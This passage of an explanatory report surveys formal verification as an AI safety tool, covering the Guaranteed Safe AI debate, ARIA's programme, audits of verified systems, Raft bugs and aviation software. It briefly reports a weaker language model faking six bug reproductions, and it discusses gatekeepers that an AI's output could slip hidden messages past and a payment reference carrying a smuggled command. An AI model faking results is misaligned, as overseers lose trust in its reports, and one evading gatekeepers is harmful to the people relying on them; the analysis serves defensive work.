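The AI system's outputs take effect only after they pass this check, so nobody has to verify the system's weights. In the payment system, the world model would cover suppliers, deliveries and the bank as well as the lists *Approved* and *Paid*. The specification might be that the probability of paying someone the company owes nothing is below 1 in 10,000.

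Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, distinguishes guarantees of different strengths: proofs that something never happens, proofs that its probability is below a certain number, and calculations that would approach such a bound if they ran for long enough. The world model must be sound, meaning that it allows for everything that can really happen, but it need not be exact. For example, it may specify only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. Similarly, the *w* in the taxiing example covers every wind up to a limit. Ammann also proposes monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a fallback if observations contradict the world model.

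In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes a stronger aim for related work with Steve Omohundro, which is to make harm "impossible according to the laws of physics". Some of the criticism of the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal is really about this aim, and Ammann replies that the proposal does not promise complete safety.

### Objections and replies

Andrew Dickson, whose critique Ammann quotes and answers, argues that a proof applies to a description of the world and not to the world itself. Engineers verified properties of the Perseverance rover's landing software before it landed on Mars in 2021, but their proofs did not cover the landing itself, which could still have failed because of a faulty transistor. Dickson also argues that physical systems that face AI threats are far too complex to model accurately enough for strong guarantees, and that nobody could measure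 their starting conditions in enough detail.

Ammann replies that a sound model needs neither the detail nor the exact starting conditions. In the taxiing example, the proof needs no wind measurements, only the limit *w*. To be certain that the limit is sound, however, a cautious engineer might raise *w* from 0.4 metres to 1 metre. Then *B* must be at least 5 + *ε*, and the proof guarantees that the aircraft stays within 5 metres only if the network makes no errors. A model can always be made sound by allowing for more, but it may then guarantee nothing useful. In a comment below Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds dismisses as "risible" the claim that models can be both sound and informative in the cases that matter. Ammann's own example of successful simplification, a table-tennis robot trained in a simulation that represents the bat's soft rubber with three springs, has no proved error bound.

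The argument is sharpest over DNA synthesis. Tegmark and Omohundro had proposed machines that provably cannot produce dangerous DNA. Hatfield-Dodds objects that determining which sequences are dangerous would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann suggests a cautious test for viruses that would reject a sequence if modelling shows that any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. This would also reject some useful gene therapies. In another comment, Omohundro describes a more modest plan in which a safety board lists permitted sequences and the proof shows only that the machine makes nothing else. This is much more feasible, but people remain responsible for what is on the list, as with the supplier register.

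This supports another of Hatfield-Dodds's objections, that Guaranteed Safe AI moves the problem into the world model without solving it. Someone then has to show that the world model matches reality, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather put that effort directly into working out what could go wrong. Ammann replies that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least writes them down for others to inspect. That is an advantage, as the questions about bank fees and withdrawn approvals showed for a much simpler specification, but the assumptions can still be false.

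Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that restricting AI to verified tools would last, because explicit software will not match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, and companies will be tempted to use the unrestricted system. A tool also becomes an agent as soon as someone asks it for the best next action and runs the answer in a loop. Omohundro's answer is to restrict what the AI system can act on. It may compute anything, but a gatekeeper lets its solution take effect only with a valid proof. This is a good answer where everything the system does to affect the world must pass through a gatekeeper. Omohundro accepts that small models on ordinary devices may become dangerous too, and concludes that the infrastructure they could attack must be secure.

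A gatekeeper might also pass a correct solution that contains a hidden message or a side effect. Ammann proposes proving that the solution is the only correct one. The AI system can then only give that solution or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit. Another commenter asks what share of useful work has solutions that anyone could prove both safe and unique. Most business tasks have many acceptable solutions, and for these Ammann would accept a limit on how much information the choice between them can convey.

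Dickson expects AI to help find proofs, but not to help soon enough with modelling and specification, which are harder. Ammann expects AI assistants to draft models and look for gaps in them, while people check the results. Dickson also asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Ammann proposes combining cryptographic signatures with tamper-resistant hardware, which adds that hardware to the trusted computing base.

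Hatfield-Dodds's broadest complaint is that advocates limit the proposal to well-understood, closed domains when defending its feasibility, but present it as necessary for advanced AI in general when arguing for its importance. Ammann does set limits, saying that the approach suits power grids and supply chains but not chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. Those limits exclude much of what language-model agents are for, including reading an invoice and judging whether it is genuine. Hatfield-Dodds also argues that a real guarantee would make run-time monitoring pointless. This is less convincing, because every guarantee depends on assumptions and a monitor can detect when one of them fails.

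### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple, lead author on the 2024 proposal, started it. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work, such as balancing a power grid, under mathematical guarantees, and so build support for a rule that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

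The programme has since changed direction. ARIA cancelled a competition for a team that would train specialized AI models to use the programme's tools. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA redirected the £18 million set aside for this work to the tools. It also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, according to its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*. The plan had assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and ARIA now considers that assumption false.

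Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026 in the programme thesis *Safeguarded AI*. The thesis describes early international agreement on gatekeepers as less likely than before, and the plan aims to make society more resilient instead. Most of the tools are still under development. They include a common mathematical language for models that mix software, physical processes and chance, and a database that accepts a theorem only with its proof. For physical systems, the plan retains a version of Simplex in which engineers certify a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller as a unit. Some of the theoretical work has ended, including Nobuko Yoshida's project on protocols with random behaviour, which ARIA's *Funded projects* lists as closed.

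ARIA's programme now prioritises cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove the security of software and hardware in real use. Their subjects range from the code on millions of Android devices to software for containing AI agents. A further call for proposals, offering £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, had a deadline of 31 October 2026, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. The programme ends in late 2027. Its earliest results are therefore likely to be proofs about ordinary software, which do not require a model of human behaviour or a formal definition of a truthful answer.

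## Audits of verified distributed systems and compilers

Verified coordination code for AI agents has not been in use for long. Its closest precedents are verified distributed systems, in which several servers keep shared data by exchanging messages, and verified compilers, which translate programs into instructions a processor can run. Independent researchers have looked for faults in both and found most of them outside the proved code.

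### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes:

| System | Purpose | Proof tool | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | Keeps several copies of a service identical, using a form of Paxos | Dafny | 34,000 |
| Verdi | The same, using Raft | Coq | 54,000 |
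| Chapar | Stores values under keys, with causal consistency | Coq | 20,000 |

Causal consistency means that anyone who sees an effect can also see its cause, for example a reply and the message it answers.

The researchers read the code and specifications, looking for unstated assumptions. They also ran the systems under a fuzzer, a program that feeds software random or damaged input. Theirs repeated and reordered network packets and made disk operations fail. Whenever they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They spent more than eight months on the search and found no errors in the protocols, but they found 16 bugs elsewhere:

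- specifications: 2
- verification tools: 3
- shim layers: 11

A shim layer is the thin, unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. Of the eleven shim bugs, five concerned communication, three disk operations, and three limits such as the maximum packet size. Nine of the eleven made servers crash or hang. Verdi had eight of the bugs, Chapar had three, and IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had none.

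One of Verdi's eight bugs is a borderline case. When a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, a function generated from verified code ran out of stack memory and crashed the leader. The proof covered the function's return value but not its memory use.

For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sorted a year of bug reports from four unverified systems: LogCabin, ZooKeeper, etcd and Cassandra. Of 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. The researchers warn against comparing totals with those of the verified prototypes, because most of these systems are far larger and have many more users. A proof of the protocol alone would cover only the 12 protocol bugs, about 2% of the total. Storage and management tools account for 390.

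### A repeated message and a hidden command

Chapar's proof assumes a reliable network. Its servers, however, used UDP, a basic internet protocol that can lose or repeat packets. Fonseca and colleagues constructed this run:

1. Client A sets *key* to "NA" and then to "Request".
2. Client B reads "Request" and sets *key-effect* to "Reply".
3. The network delivers A's first update a second time. The server applies it again, which changes *key* back to "NA".
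4. Client C reads "Reply" and then "NA", so it sees the reply but not the request.

Before applying an update, a Chapar server checks that it has already applied everything the update depends on. An old update passes this check.

The same fault could occur in the payment system if each executor had its own copy of the supplier register. Suppose an employee enters a supplier's bank account and later replaces it. The approver sees the new account and approves a bill. If the network then delivers the first update again, the executor's copy goes back to the old account, and the executor pays that account. The payment matches its approval in number, payee and amount, so both of the company's rules hold. Numbering the updates and ignoring any that are out of date would prevent the error.

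Verdi's bug arose because the server used line breaks to separate commands and spaces to separate their parts, but did not check whether a client's data contained these characters. The researchers requested the value of a key whose name included a line break and a second request. The server carried out both requests and sent two answers, but the client expected one. Each later request therefore received the answer to the one before it. A request for *key1* returned the value of *key2*, and the next request, for *key2*, returned the value of *key1*.

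A language model's output is this kind of data. Suppose the coordination code sends each approved payment to the bank's software as a line of text, and the planner copies the payment reference from the invoice. A reference that contains a line break and a second payment command would cause a payment that nobody approved. The model only has to copy the reference accurately for this to happen, whereas in a prompt injection it has to obey the attacker. *Paid* would list only one payment, so the proof of the approval rule would remain valid. The bank's receipts could also shift by one place, so that the system records the wrong bills as paid. The usual repair is to send the length of each field before its contents, so that no character in the field can end it early.

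### Faults in specifications and tools

IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request exactly once. The code did filter out repeated requests, but Fonseca and colleagues disabled the filter by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because they had proved linearizability, which, as they understand it, does not include this requirement. They added a comment to the code to say so. Similarly, if the payment system's specification left out the words "no number occurs twice in *Paid*", a program that paid some bills twice could pass verification.

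The other specification bug was in a test program for Chapar's clients. An assertion repeated the condition of the branch that contained it, so it could never fail.

A useful way to test a specification is to break the program deliberately and see whether the proof fails. *MutDafny* (2025) automates this test for programs in Dafny, the language used for IronFleet, and its evaluation used 118,458 pairs of original and altered programs. For the payment system, an engineer could delete the approval check and check that verification fails.

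The bugs in the verification tools were simple, but one was serious. When the prover crashed, IronFleet's build tool accepted any program, including one that asserted a falsehood, because it read a message reporting no errors and stopped before the next message, which reported the crash. IronFleet came with a prover that could not start because of incompatible libraries, so this could easily happen in practice. Another bug made the verifier report success when it was interrupted. None of these faults was in the code that reasons about proofs. Giving the tools a false claim and checking that they reject it would expose the first two. Such tests, together with the fuzzer, detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

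### CompCert and other C compilers

CompCert is a compiler for the programming language C with a machine-checked proof that its main stages preserve a program's meaning. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested it with Csmith, which generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If the output from one compiler's version differed from the majority, that compiler was probably wrong. Csmith has to avoid programs whose meaning the C standard leaves open, because correct compilers can produce different results for them.

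Over three years, the researchers reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source ones. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

The faults found in CompCert were in and around its unproved parts. Six mistranslations came from the front end, which reads the source program and was not verified at the time. One of them made the compiler treat −1 as greater than a value that was always 0 or 1. Two more came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so CompCert produced instructions in which the number did not fit. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected these instructions, as CompCert's developers had assumed it would. The researchers also found a handful of crashes.

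Tests with Csmith found bugs in the middle stages, where compilers optimize programs, of every compiler tested except CompCert, despite about six years of processor time. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could not find a mistranslation. This is strong evidence that the proved part is correct, because Csmith was designed mainly to find bugs in the middle stages. CompCert's main developer responded to the bugs found in its front end by extending the proof to some of the code responsible.

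By contrast, nobody has verified the 100,000-line compiler that Anthropic's AI agents wrote in two weeks, though it can compile Linux. Leo de Moura, chief architect of Lean, describes it in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). *FM-Agent* (2026), which uses language models to reason about code, reports 339 bugs in the compiler, 111 of which produce incorrect intermediate code. This total cannot be compared with those from the audits of verified systems because the search methods differ too much.

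### A compression library that AI agents wrote and proved

lean-zip is a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, written in Lean. De Moura reports that Claude, without special training in theorem proving, wrote and proved it with little human guidance. Its main theorem is:

- for all *data* shorter than 2³⁰ bytes and every compression level, decompress(compress(*data*, *level*)) = *data*.

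The size limit, about one gigabyte, comes from how Claude constructed the proof. The theorem covers only files that lean-zip has compressed, not damaged or malicious files from elsewhere. A program that left the data unchanged would also satisfy it. Further proofs deal with parts of the compression format.

In April 2026 a programmer tested the library and described the results in the blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. A Claude agent received a copy without the theorems and documentation, so that it would not learn the code was verified and give up. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, completing 105,823,818 executions, and wrote 48 malicious files by hand. It found no memory faults in the verified application code but two faults outside it.

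One fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code on which every compiled Lean program depends. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + *n* bytes. This sum wraps around to zero at 2⁶⁴, so for *n* = 2⁶⁴ − 1 the runtime reserved only 23 bytes, and the program could then write past the end of that space. A 156-byte ZIP file with a stated compressed size of 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes could trigger the fault. Lean's developers (2026) fixed it in a release dated 14 April, and such a request now produces an "out of memory" error. The fault was in the runtime and not in the proof checker, so it does not cast doubt on the theorem.

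The other fault was in lean-zip's own archive parser, which had no proofs. The parser used the size stated in a ZIP file without checking it and tried to reserve that much memory, which crashed the program. The *unzip* program first compares the stated size with the size of the file.

An agent system that opens files from outsiders could have both kinds of fault. A proof about the payment function would not help if a malicious attachment crashed the process that runs it or overwrote its memory.

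### What an audit without findings can establish

The 105 million executions are weaker evidence for the theorem than they may appear. They were spread over six parts of the library, including the unverified ZIP extraction. Because the tools looked for crashes and memory errors, they could have missed output that was wrong but well-formed. Lean's safeguards also rule out many memory errors even in programs without theorems, and the Claude agent gave Lean much of the credit.

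Other audits have similar gaps. Csmith's programs contained no strings, floating-point numbers or recursion, so its results don't show how CompCert handles them. Fonseca and colleagues did not search operating systems, hardware or the core of the proof tools, which partly explains why the bugs they found cluster in the shim layers. But they did search the protocols for months, so finding fewer bugs there than in the shim layers is evidence about where faults tend to occur.

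The study does not show that the proved parts have no faults. Lecture notes on it, MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, say that the verified components have no bugs only "as far as we know". They add that the proof tools are complex and that developers can easily accept a lemma without proving it. De Moura describes how researchers at the National University of Singapore, while verifying Rabia, a protocol for agreement between servers, found an inconsistency in a previous formal verification. It had gone unnoticed in two separate tools.

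### From the Raft design to Raft programs

Most teams prove or check a design and then write the code by hand, which can introduce errors. The Raft protocol, for example, has a written proof, a model-checked TLA+ specification and a machine-checked proof, but programmers have written hundreds of open-source versions from the description in the original paper.

In July 2026 Lim and two colleagues at Antithesis reported bugs in every Raft implementation they had tested, and named four. Antithesis sells a testing service, so it has an interest in showing that formal methods and ordinary tests are not enough. It gives details only for HashiCorp Raft, but it published a bug report for that implementation with the test program, so others can check those findings.

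The most serious bug is a race. Raft divides time into numbered terms, each with at most one leader, and the leader labels every new log entry with the current term. The following can happen in HashiCorp Raft:

1. Server A is the leader in term 5. Server B has won the election for term 6, but A does not know this yet.
2. A receives a command from a client and begins to create a log entry.
3. A message from B arrives on a separate thread and changes A's current term to 6.
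4. A labels its entry with term 6 and sends it to the other servers.
5. B, the real leader in term 6, puts a different command at the same position in the log.

Both entries now have the same position and term, so the servers cannot detect the difference and may carry out different commands. In one of Antithesis's runs, one server's 244th command differed from that of the other two. As with the two executors, the code checks one value and then acts on another. Model checking the TLA+ specification could not have found the bug, because in the specification each server handles a message in one indivisible step, whereas HashiCorp's programmers had moved some messages to a separate thread, presumably for speed.

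The other two bugs can stop a server or the whole cluster from making progress. They are in leadership transfer and snapshot installation, which the TLA+ specification does not cover.

*Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence from AI agents that read a system's code, write a TLA+ model of it and compare the model with recorded runs. The agents then model-check the TLA+ model and try to reproduce each violation in the real program. They found 249 bugs in 48 systems, including between one and ten in each of the 15 dedicated Raft libraries. The researchers have reported 89 of the bugs, and developers have confirmed 68. One bug in HashiCorp Raft occurs when the leader's disk stalls. The leader keeps sending the messages that show it is alive, so the other servers do not replace it, and the cluster can no longer commit anything.

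Checking a system took a median of 3.7 hours and cost $57, whereas the researchers had spent months writing earlier models by hand. Looking for differences between a design and its code therefore takes much less time and money, but it is not a refinement proof, because the recorded runs cover only behaviour that occurred and the agents may leave something important out of the model. The agents also infer the intended properties largely from the code and its history, so they could mistake an old bug for a design decision. When the researchers used a weaker language model, it faked six reproductions by putting illegal states directly into the running system.

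### Formal methods at Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has used TLA+ since 2011. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015) describes its use on ten large systems. In DynamoDB, a database, the model checker found a bug that could lose data and that design reviews, code reviews and extensive testing had missed. The shortest run that exposed the bug was 35 steps long. For another algorithm, engineers had already designed and reviewed a fix for a known bug, but the checker showed that the bug could still occur, so they had to design a stronger fix. Engineers typically needed two to three weeks to learn TLA+ and get useful results.

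These are Amazon engineers' accounts of their own work, without a comparison group. The engineers acknowledge the main limitation. When colleagues asked how they knew that the code implemented the checked design, they answered "we do not know".

Ten years later, Brooker and Desai's *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* described several ways to narrow this gap. Many AWS teams now write their designs in P, a language closer to ordinary programming than TLA+. Since 2023, the tool PObserve has compared the logs of running systems with the P specification, both in tests and in production. PObserve can find a departure from the design only after it happens, and only if the logs record it. AWS also runs distributed systems in a simulator that controls the timing and order of messages, so engineers can repeat rare failures exactly. For a few critical components, such as the boundary between a customer's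 virtual machine and its host, engineers prove properties of the code itself.

A system can fail while satisfying its specification. Suppose a server slows down briefly and its clients resend their requests after a timeout. The extra requests slow the server further and cause more timeouts, and the system may not recover until someone reduces the load. The 2015 article notes that such a system still makes progress eventually, so it breaks no liveness property, although customers cannot use it. Brooker and Desai call failures of this type one of the most important causes of unavailability in cloud systems, and name "retry N times on timeout" as a common rule that leads to them. AWS studies these failures with simulations that estimate delays and load, some based on the same TLA+ and P models that engineers wrote to check correctness. Agent harnesses that repeat slow model calls could cause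 the same problem.

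## The record of verified software in aviation

Aircraft manufacturers have to convince a regulator before a new model can carry passengers, whereas Amazon's engineers decide how much of their software to verify. The aviation industry therefore has written rules for when a proof counts as evidence. When an aircraft crashes, public investigations also examine the assumptions behind its design.

### From requirements to code

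Most manufacturers follow DO-178C, a standard that the US body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE published in 2011. It has five levels, from Level A, for software whose failure could cause a crash, to Level E, for software whose failure would not affect safety. Level A has 71 objectives and Level D has 26. According to EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025*, a failure that calls for Level A on a large passenger aircraft may call only for Level C on some small ones.

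The standard's central idea is traceability. Engineers derive software requirements from the aircraft's requirements, a detailed design from those, and code from the design, recording the link at each stage. They derive tests from the requirements, not from the code. If the tests never run a line of code, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the line should not be there.

At Level A, the tests must also show that each part of a condition can change the outcome on its own. The payment function pays an amount *a* if *a* > 0 and *S* + *a* ≤ 100. When *S* is 60, three tests are enough. An amount of 30 passes both checks, 50 fails only the budget check, and −50 fails only the sign check. These tests would still not detect the race between the two executors.

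A supplement called DO-333 lets manufacturers replace reviews and some tests with proof. The manufacturer must use a notation with an exact mathematical meaning, use a method that never reports a property as true when it might be false, and justify every assumption. If a proof about source code replaces tests of the compiled program, the manufacturer must also show that the compiler preserved the proved property. Some tests on the real hardware are still required, because a proof about code cannot show whether the processor behaves differently from its manual.

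Airbus used proof in this way before DO-333 existed. For parts of the A380's software, engineers wrote the detailed requirements of individual C functions as logical conditions on their inputs and outputs. A tool called Caveat proved that the functions met these conditions. The proofs replaced tests of those functions, but Airbus still tested the assembled software. In 2003 another tool, Astrée, showed that the A340's main flight-control program, with 132,000 lines of C, could not divide by zero, overflow or read outside its memory. That analysis covered every possible input but did not check whether the program steers the aircraft correctly.

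### When is collision advice safe?

ACAS X, a collision avoidance system developed under the US Federal Aviation Administration, tells pilots to change or keep their vertical speed when another aircraft comes too close. A typical advisory is "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". The system chooses among 16 advisories using a table of scores rather than rules written by hand. A program calculated the scores for hundreds of billions of situations, with a large penalty for near-collisions and a small one for alerts. The small neural networks used in competitions between verification tools come from ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft.

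Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, studied a development version of this table, working with the system's developers. The table was too large to verify directly. The researchers instead derived a formula for the situations in which an advisory is safe, proved the formula correct, and compared it with the table. A near-collision here means that the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The formal model makes these assumptions:

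- The pilot starts to follow an advisory within 5 seconds and accelerates up or down at a quarter of gravity or more until the aircraft reaches the advised vertical speed. For advisories that strengthen an earlier one, the figures are 3 seconds and a third of gravity.
- The pilot's own aircraft does not turn.
- The intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed, whatever happens.
- The system knows both aircraft's positions and speeds exactly.

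Take an advisory to climb, and suppose the pilot reacts at once. Let *v* be the present climb rate and *u* the advised one, both relative to the intruder, and let *a* be the minimum acceleration. A pilot who does no more than the advisory asks will have gained this height after *t* seconds:

- *m*(*t*) = *vt* + *at*²/2 until the aircraft reaches the rate *u*;
- *m*(*t*) = *ut* − (*u* − *v*)²/(2*a*) afterwards.

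If the intruder starts at horizontal distance *r* and height *h* relative to the pilot's aircraft, and the two close at speed *s*, the advisory is safe when, at every future time *t*,

- |*r* − *st*| > 500 or *h* < *m*(*t*) − 100.

An intruder above the climbing path is never safe at close range, because the pilot may climb faster than the minimum.

Suppose both aircraft are flying level at the same height and closing at 500 feet per second. The advisory is to climb at 25 feet per second, and the pilot accelerates to that rate at a quarter of gravity, or about 8 feet per second squared. The pilot's aircraft needs about 5.6 seconds to gain 100 feet, so the advisory is safe if the intruder is more than about 3,300 feet away. If the pilot flies level for 5 seconds before reacting, that distance rises to about 5,800 feet. The researchers' version with a delay is more conservative, because it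 accounts for the possibility that the pilot accelerates in the wrong direction during the delay.

The theorem states that no near-collision occurs if every advisory satisfies its formula when the system issues it. This holds for any sequence of such advisories and every response that complies with them. The formal model treats the pilot's acceleration as a nondeterministic choice above the minimum and uses equations of motion to describe how the aircraft move between decisions. The proof checker KeYmaera verified the argument. The theorem does not depend on how the system picks its advisories, so it would also apply to advisories from a neural network.

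### Fifteen billion conflicts with the real table

The researchers then checked the advisory at all 648,591,384,375 points in the table. They counted a point as a counterexample if the table's advisory did not satisfy the formula but another advisory would have. Assuming a pilot delay of 3 seconds, they found 15.2 billion counterexamples, or 2.3% of the points. The other 97.7% include unsafe points where no advisory satisfies the formula, as when two aircraft are already too close to avoid each other.

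Some of the conflicts were real faults. In one, the pilot's aircraft was climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, and an intruder 1,200 feet above it was descending at the same rate. They would have passed each other's height with ample separation. Following the table's advice not to climb would have levelled the pilot's aircraft off in the intruder's path and caused a near-collision about 20 seconds later. The cause was an inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet, which the developers began correcting. They had also found similar behaviour through simulation.

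In other cases the table gave no advisory when it should have. In one, an intruder was 1,000 feet above, almost overhead and descending quickly. A one-second delay allowed the pilot to start climbing, after which even an instruction to descend could come too late.

Many counterexamples were deliberate compromises. ACAS X often begins with a mild advisory and strengthens it only if the danger grows, since pilots may come to ignore a system that interrupts them too often. The original formula rejects such an advisory because it assumes that the pilot will follow the advisory forever. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) therefore proves a second formula, which also accepts an advisory if a later one can still correct it. The ranges in the table come from 16 combinations of assumed delay and acceleration.

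| Condition on the advisory | Situations checked | Counterexamples | No advisory satisfies the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe if followed forever | 196 billion | 14.8–15.5 billion | 10.4–13.5 billion |
| Safe, or correctable later | 648 billion | 32–899 million | 11.0–14.2 billion |

The first row covers only situations without an earlier advisory, and almost 8% of them are counterexamples. These percentages don't measure how often pilots would get bad advice, because rare and common situations count equally.

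The remaining millions of cases deserve more attention because a later advisory is not guaranteed to correct them. In one, both aircraft were descending, 300 feet apart vertically, and the table's advisory was to keep descending at 2,000 feet per minute or more. Even the strongest descent the system can request, 2,500 feet per minute, would not have been enough to get clear, but an instruction to climb would have worked.

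Even so, a counterexample is not necessarily dangerous, because the formulas are sufficient for safety but not necessary, and so reject some harmless advice. The comparison can also miss unsafe advice. It covers the points in the table but not the values ACAS X calculates between them, and it ignores corrections the system makes in flight, for instance near the ground. Jeannin and colleagues call it a thorough test of the table rather than a verification. They also discussed with the developers a design that would check each advisory against the formulas in flight and replace any that failed with a safe one. This would be a run-time monitor, much like the payment function or the switch in a Simplex arrangement.

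### An intruder that manoeuvres

The assumption that the intruder flies straight is least plausible when the aircraft are at risk of colliding, because the intruder's pilot may also be trying to avoid a collision. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, modelled the encounter as a two-player game instead. The intruder may accelerate up or down by any amount up to a limit *c* and may change its acceleration as often as it likes. The pilot of the other aircraft knows *c* but not what the intruder will do next.

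The proof gives the pilot a winning strategy. To follow an advisory to climb, the pilot accelerates upwards at *a* + *c* instead of *a*. The intruder can accelerate upwards at no more than *c*, so the difference between the two accelerations is at least *a*. The aircraft therefore separate at least as fast as they would if the intruder flew straight, and the original safe region remains valid. Once the aircraft reaches the advised relative rate, the pilot continues to accelerate at *c* in case the intruder does the same. The theorem applies only if the aircraft can accelerate at *a* + *c*, so it does not cover an intruder that is much more agile.

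This gain comes with a weaker guarantee. The theorem for the game shows only that some response is safe, whereas the earlier theorem showed that every response complying with the advisory was safe. A pilot who accelerates at the minimum of a quarter of gravity may therefore not be using a safe response. Similarly, a proof that a buyer's AI agent has a strategy that avoids overspending whatever the sellers do would not show that the agent follows it, so code would have to enforce the strategy.

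Cleaveland and colleagues also let the intruder vary its horizontal closing speed up to a maximum, but not turn back to chase the other aircraft. They have not combined this freedom with advisories that later advisories can correct, and the pilot's own aircraft still cannot turn. Allowing later corrections made the proofs much larger. The simplest took 163 steps and 18 seconds to check, and the most general took 2,782 steps and 23 minutes. The researchers did not repeat the comparison with the ACAS X table.

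### A verified kernel on an unmanned helicopter

Collision avoidance assumes that no attacker controls the software on board. HACMS, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017, examined what happens when an attacker controls part of it. One of its test vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Its mission computer communicates with the ground and runs equipment such as the camera.

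Engineers rebuilt this computer's software on seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines. A kernel decides which programs can use which memory and devices. In seL4, a program needs a capability to use any of them, which is a permission that only the kernel can change. Machine-checked proofs show that the kernel's C code behaves only as its specification allows. They also show that, in a correctly configured system, a component can alter only the data its capabilities allow. On some processors, the proofs also cover the kernel's compiled code and the secrecy of data. The proofs assume that the hardware works as documented and that the code that starts the machine is correct. They do not rule out leaks through timing.

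The camera software ran on an ordinary, unverified copy of Linux in its own compartment. In 2015 DARPA gave a team of professional attackers six weeks, the source code and full control of that compartment. The attackers could crash the compartment, but they could not break out of it or disrupt the helicopter's flight. At the start of the programme, a similar team could have taken over the helicopter easily. The test does not prove that a breakout is impossible, but the attackers began with access that an outsider would first have to gain.

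An AI agent can take the place of the camera software. Suppose the agent's planner and payment function run in separate compartments connected by a single message channel, and only the payment function's compartment holds the bank password. The planner could then write and run any program, even with full control of its own copy of Linux, and still could not read the password or contact the bank. Engineers could then largely prove, for one computer, the earlier environment assumption that there is no other route to the account.

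The kernel does not examine what passes through a permitted channel. Compromised camera software could send false pictures to the ground, and a manipulated planner could send a well-formed request to pay a fraudster. The kernel also enforces whatever configuration the engineers choose. If they give two supposedly isolated agents access to the same memory, the agents can communicate even though the proofs remain valid.

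### MCAS and the wrong requirement

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had added it to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s when the nose was high relative to the airflow. MCAS took the angle between the nose and the airflow from one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. On the flight that crashed in 2018, the sensor in use was wrong by 21 degrees.

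Indonesia's transport safety committee, which investigated the first crash, found that Boeing had made incorrect assumptions about how pilots would respond to a malfunction. Because of these assumptions, relying on a single sensor had seemed acceptable and had met the certification requirements. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to unexpected nose-down movements in a simulator, but without the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off. Boeing assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds, but according to a 2020 US congressional investigation, one of its test pilots had needed more than ten.

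A refinement proof would not have prevented this. The requirement was, roughly, to move the nose down when the sensor reading was too high, and the code did so. A proof that the aircraft stayed controllable would also have had to assume that the reading was accurate and that the pilot would respond in time. Writing down these assumptions would have let reviewers object to them, but reviewers might have accepted the second one, since it followed the industry's usual guidelines. The ACAS X theorem also depends on how quickly pilots respond.

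The investigations did find one case in which software failed to meet its requirements. An alert meant to tell pilots when the two sensors disagreed worked only on aircraft with an optional display. Traceability is meant to catch such errors but did not catch this one before airlines received the aircraft. After the crashes, Boeing changed the requirements for MCAS so that it compares both sensors, acts only once per event and never moves the nose further than the pilot can counteract with the control column.

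### Rules for machine learning

Trained networks do not fit DO-178C, because no individual parameter in a network implements a requirement such as "recognize a runway". *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) traces the problem to the shift from requirements-driven to data-driven development. Regulators and industry are therefore writing separate rules for these networks, which were still unfinished in early December 2026.

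The main industry standard is ED-324, which the US organization SAE calls ARP6983. Its target publication date has moved several times. In August 2025, slides in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026, and EUROCAE's annual report later gave the third quarter. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

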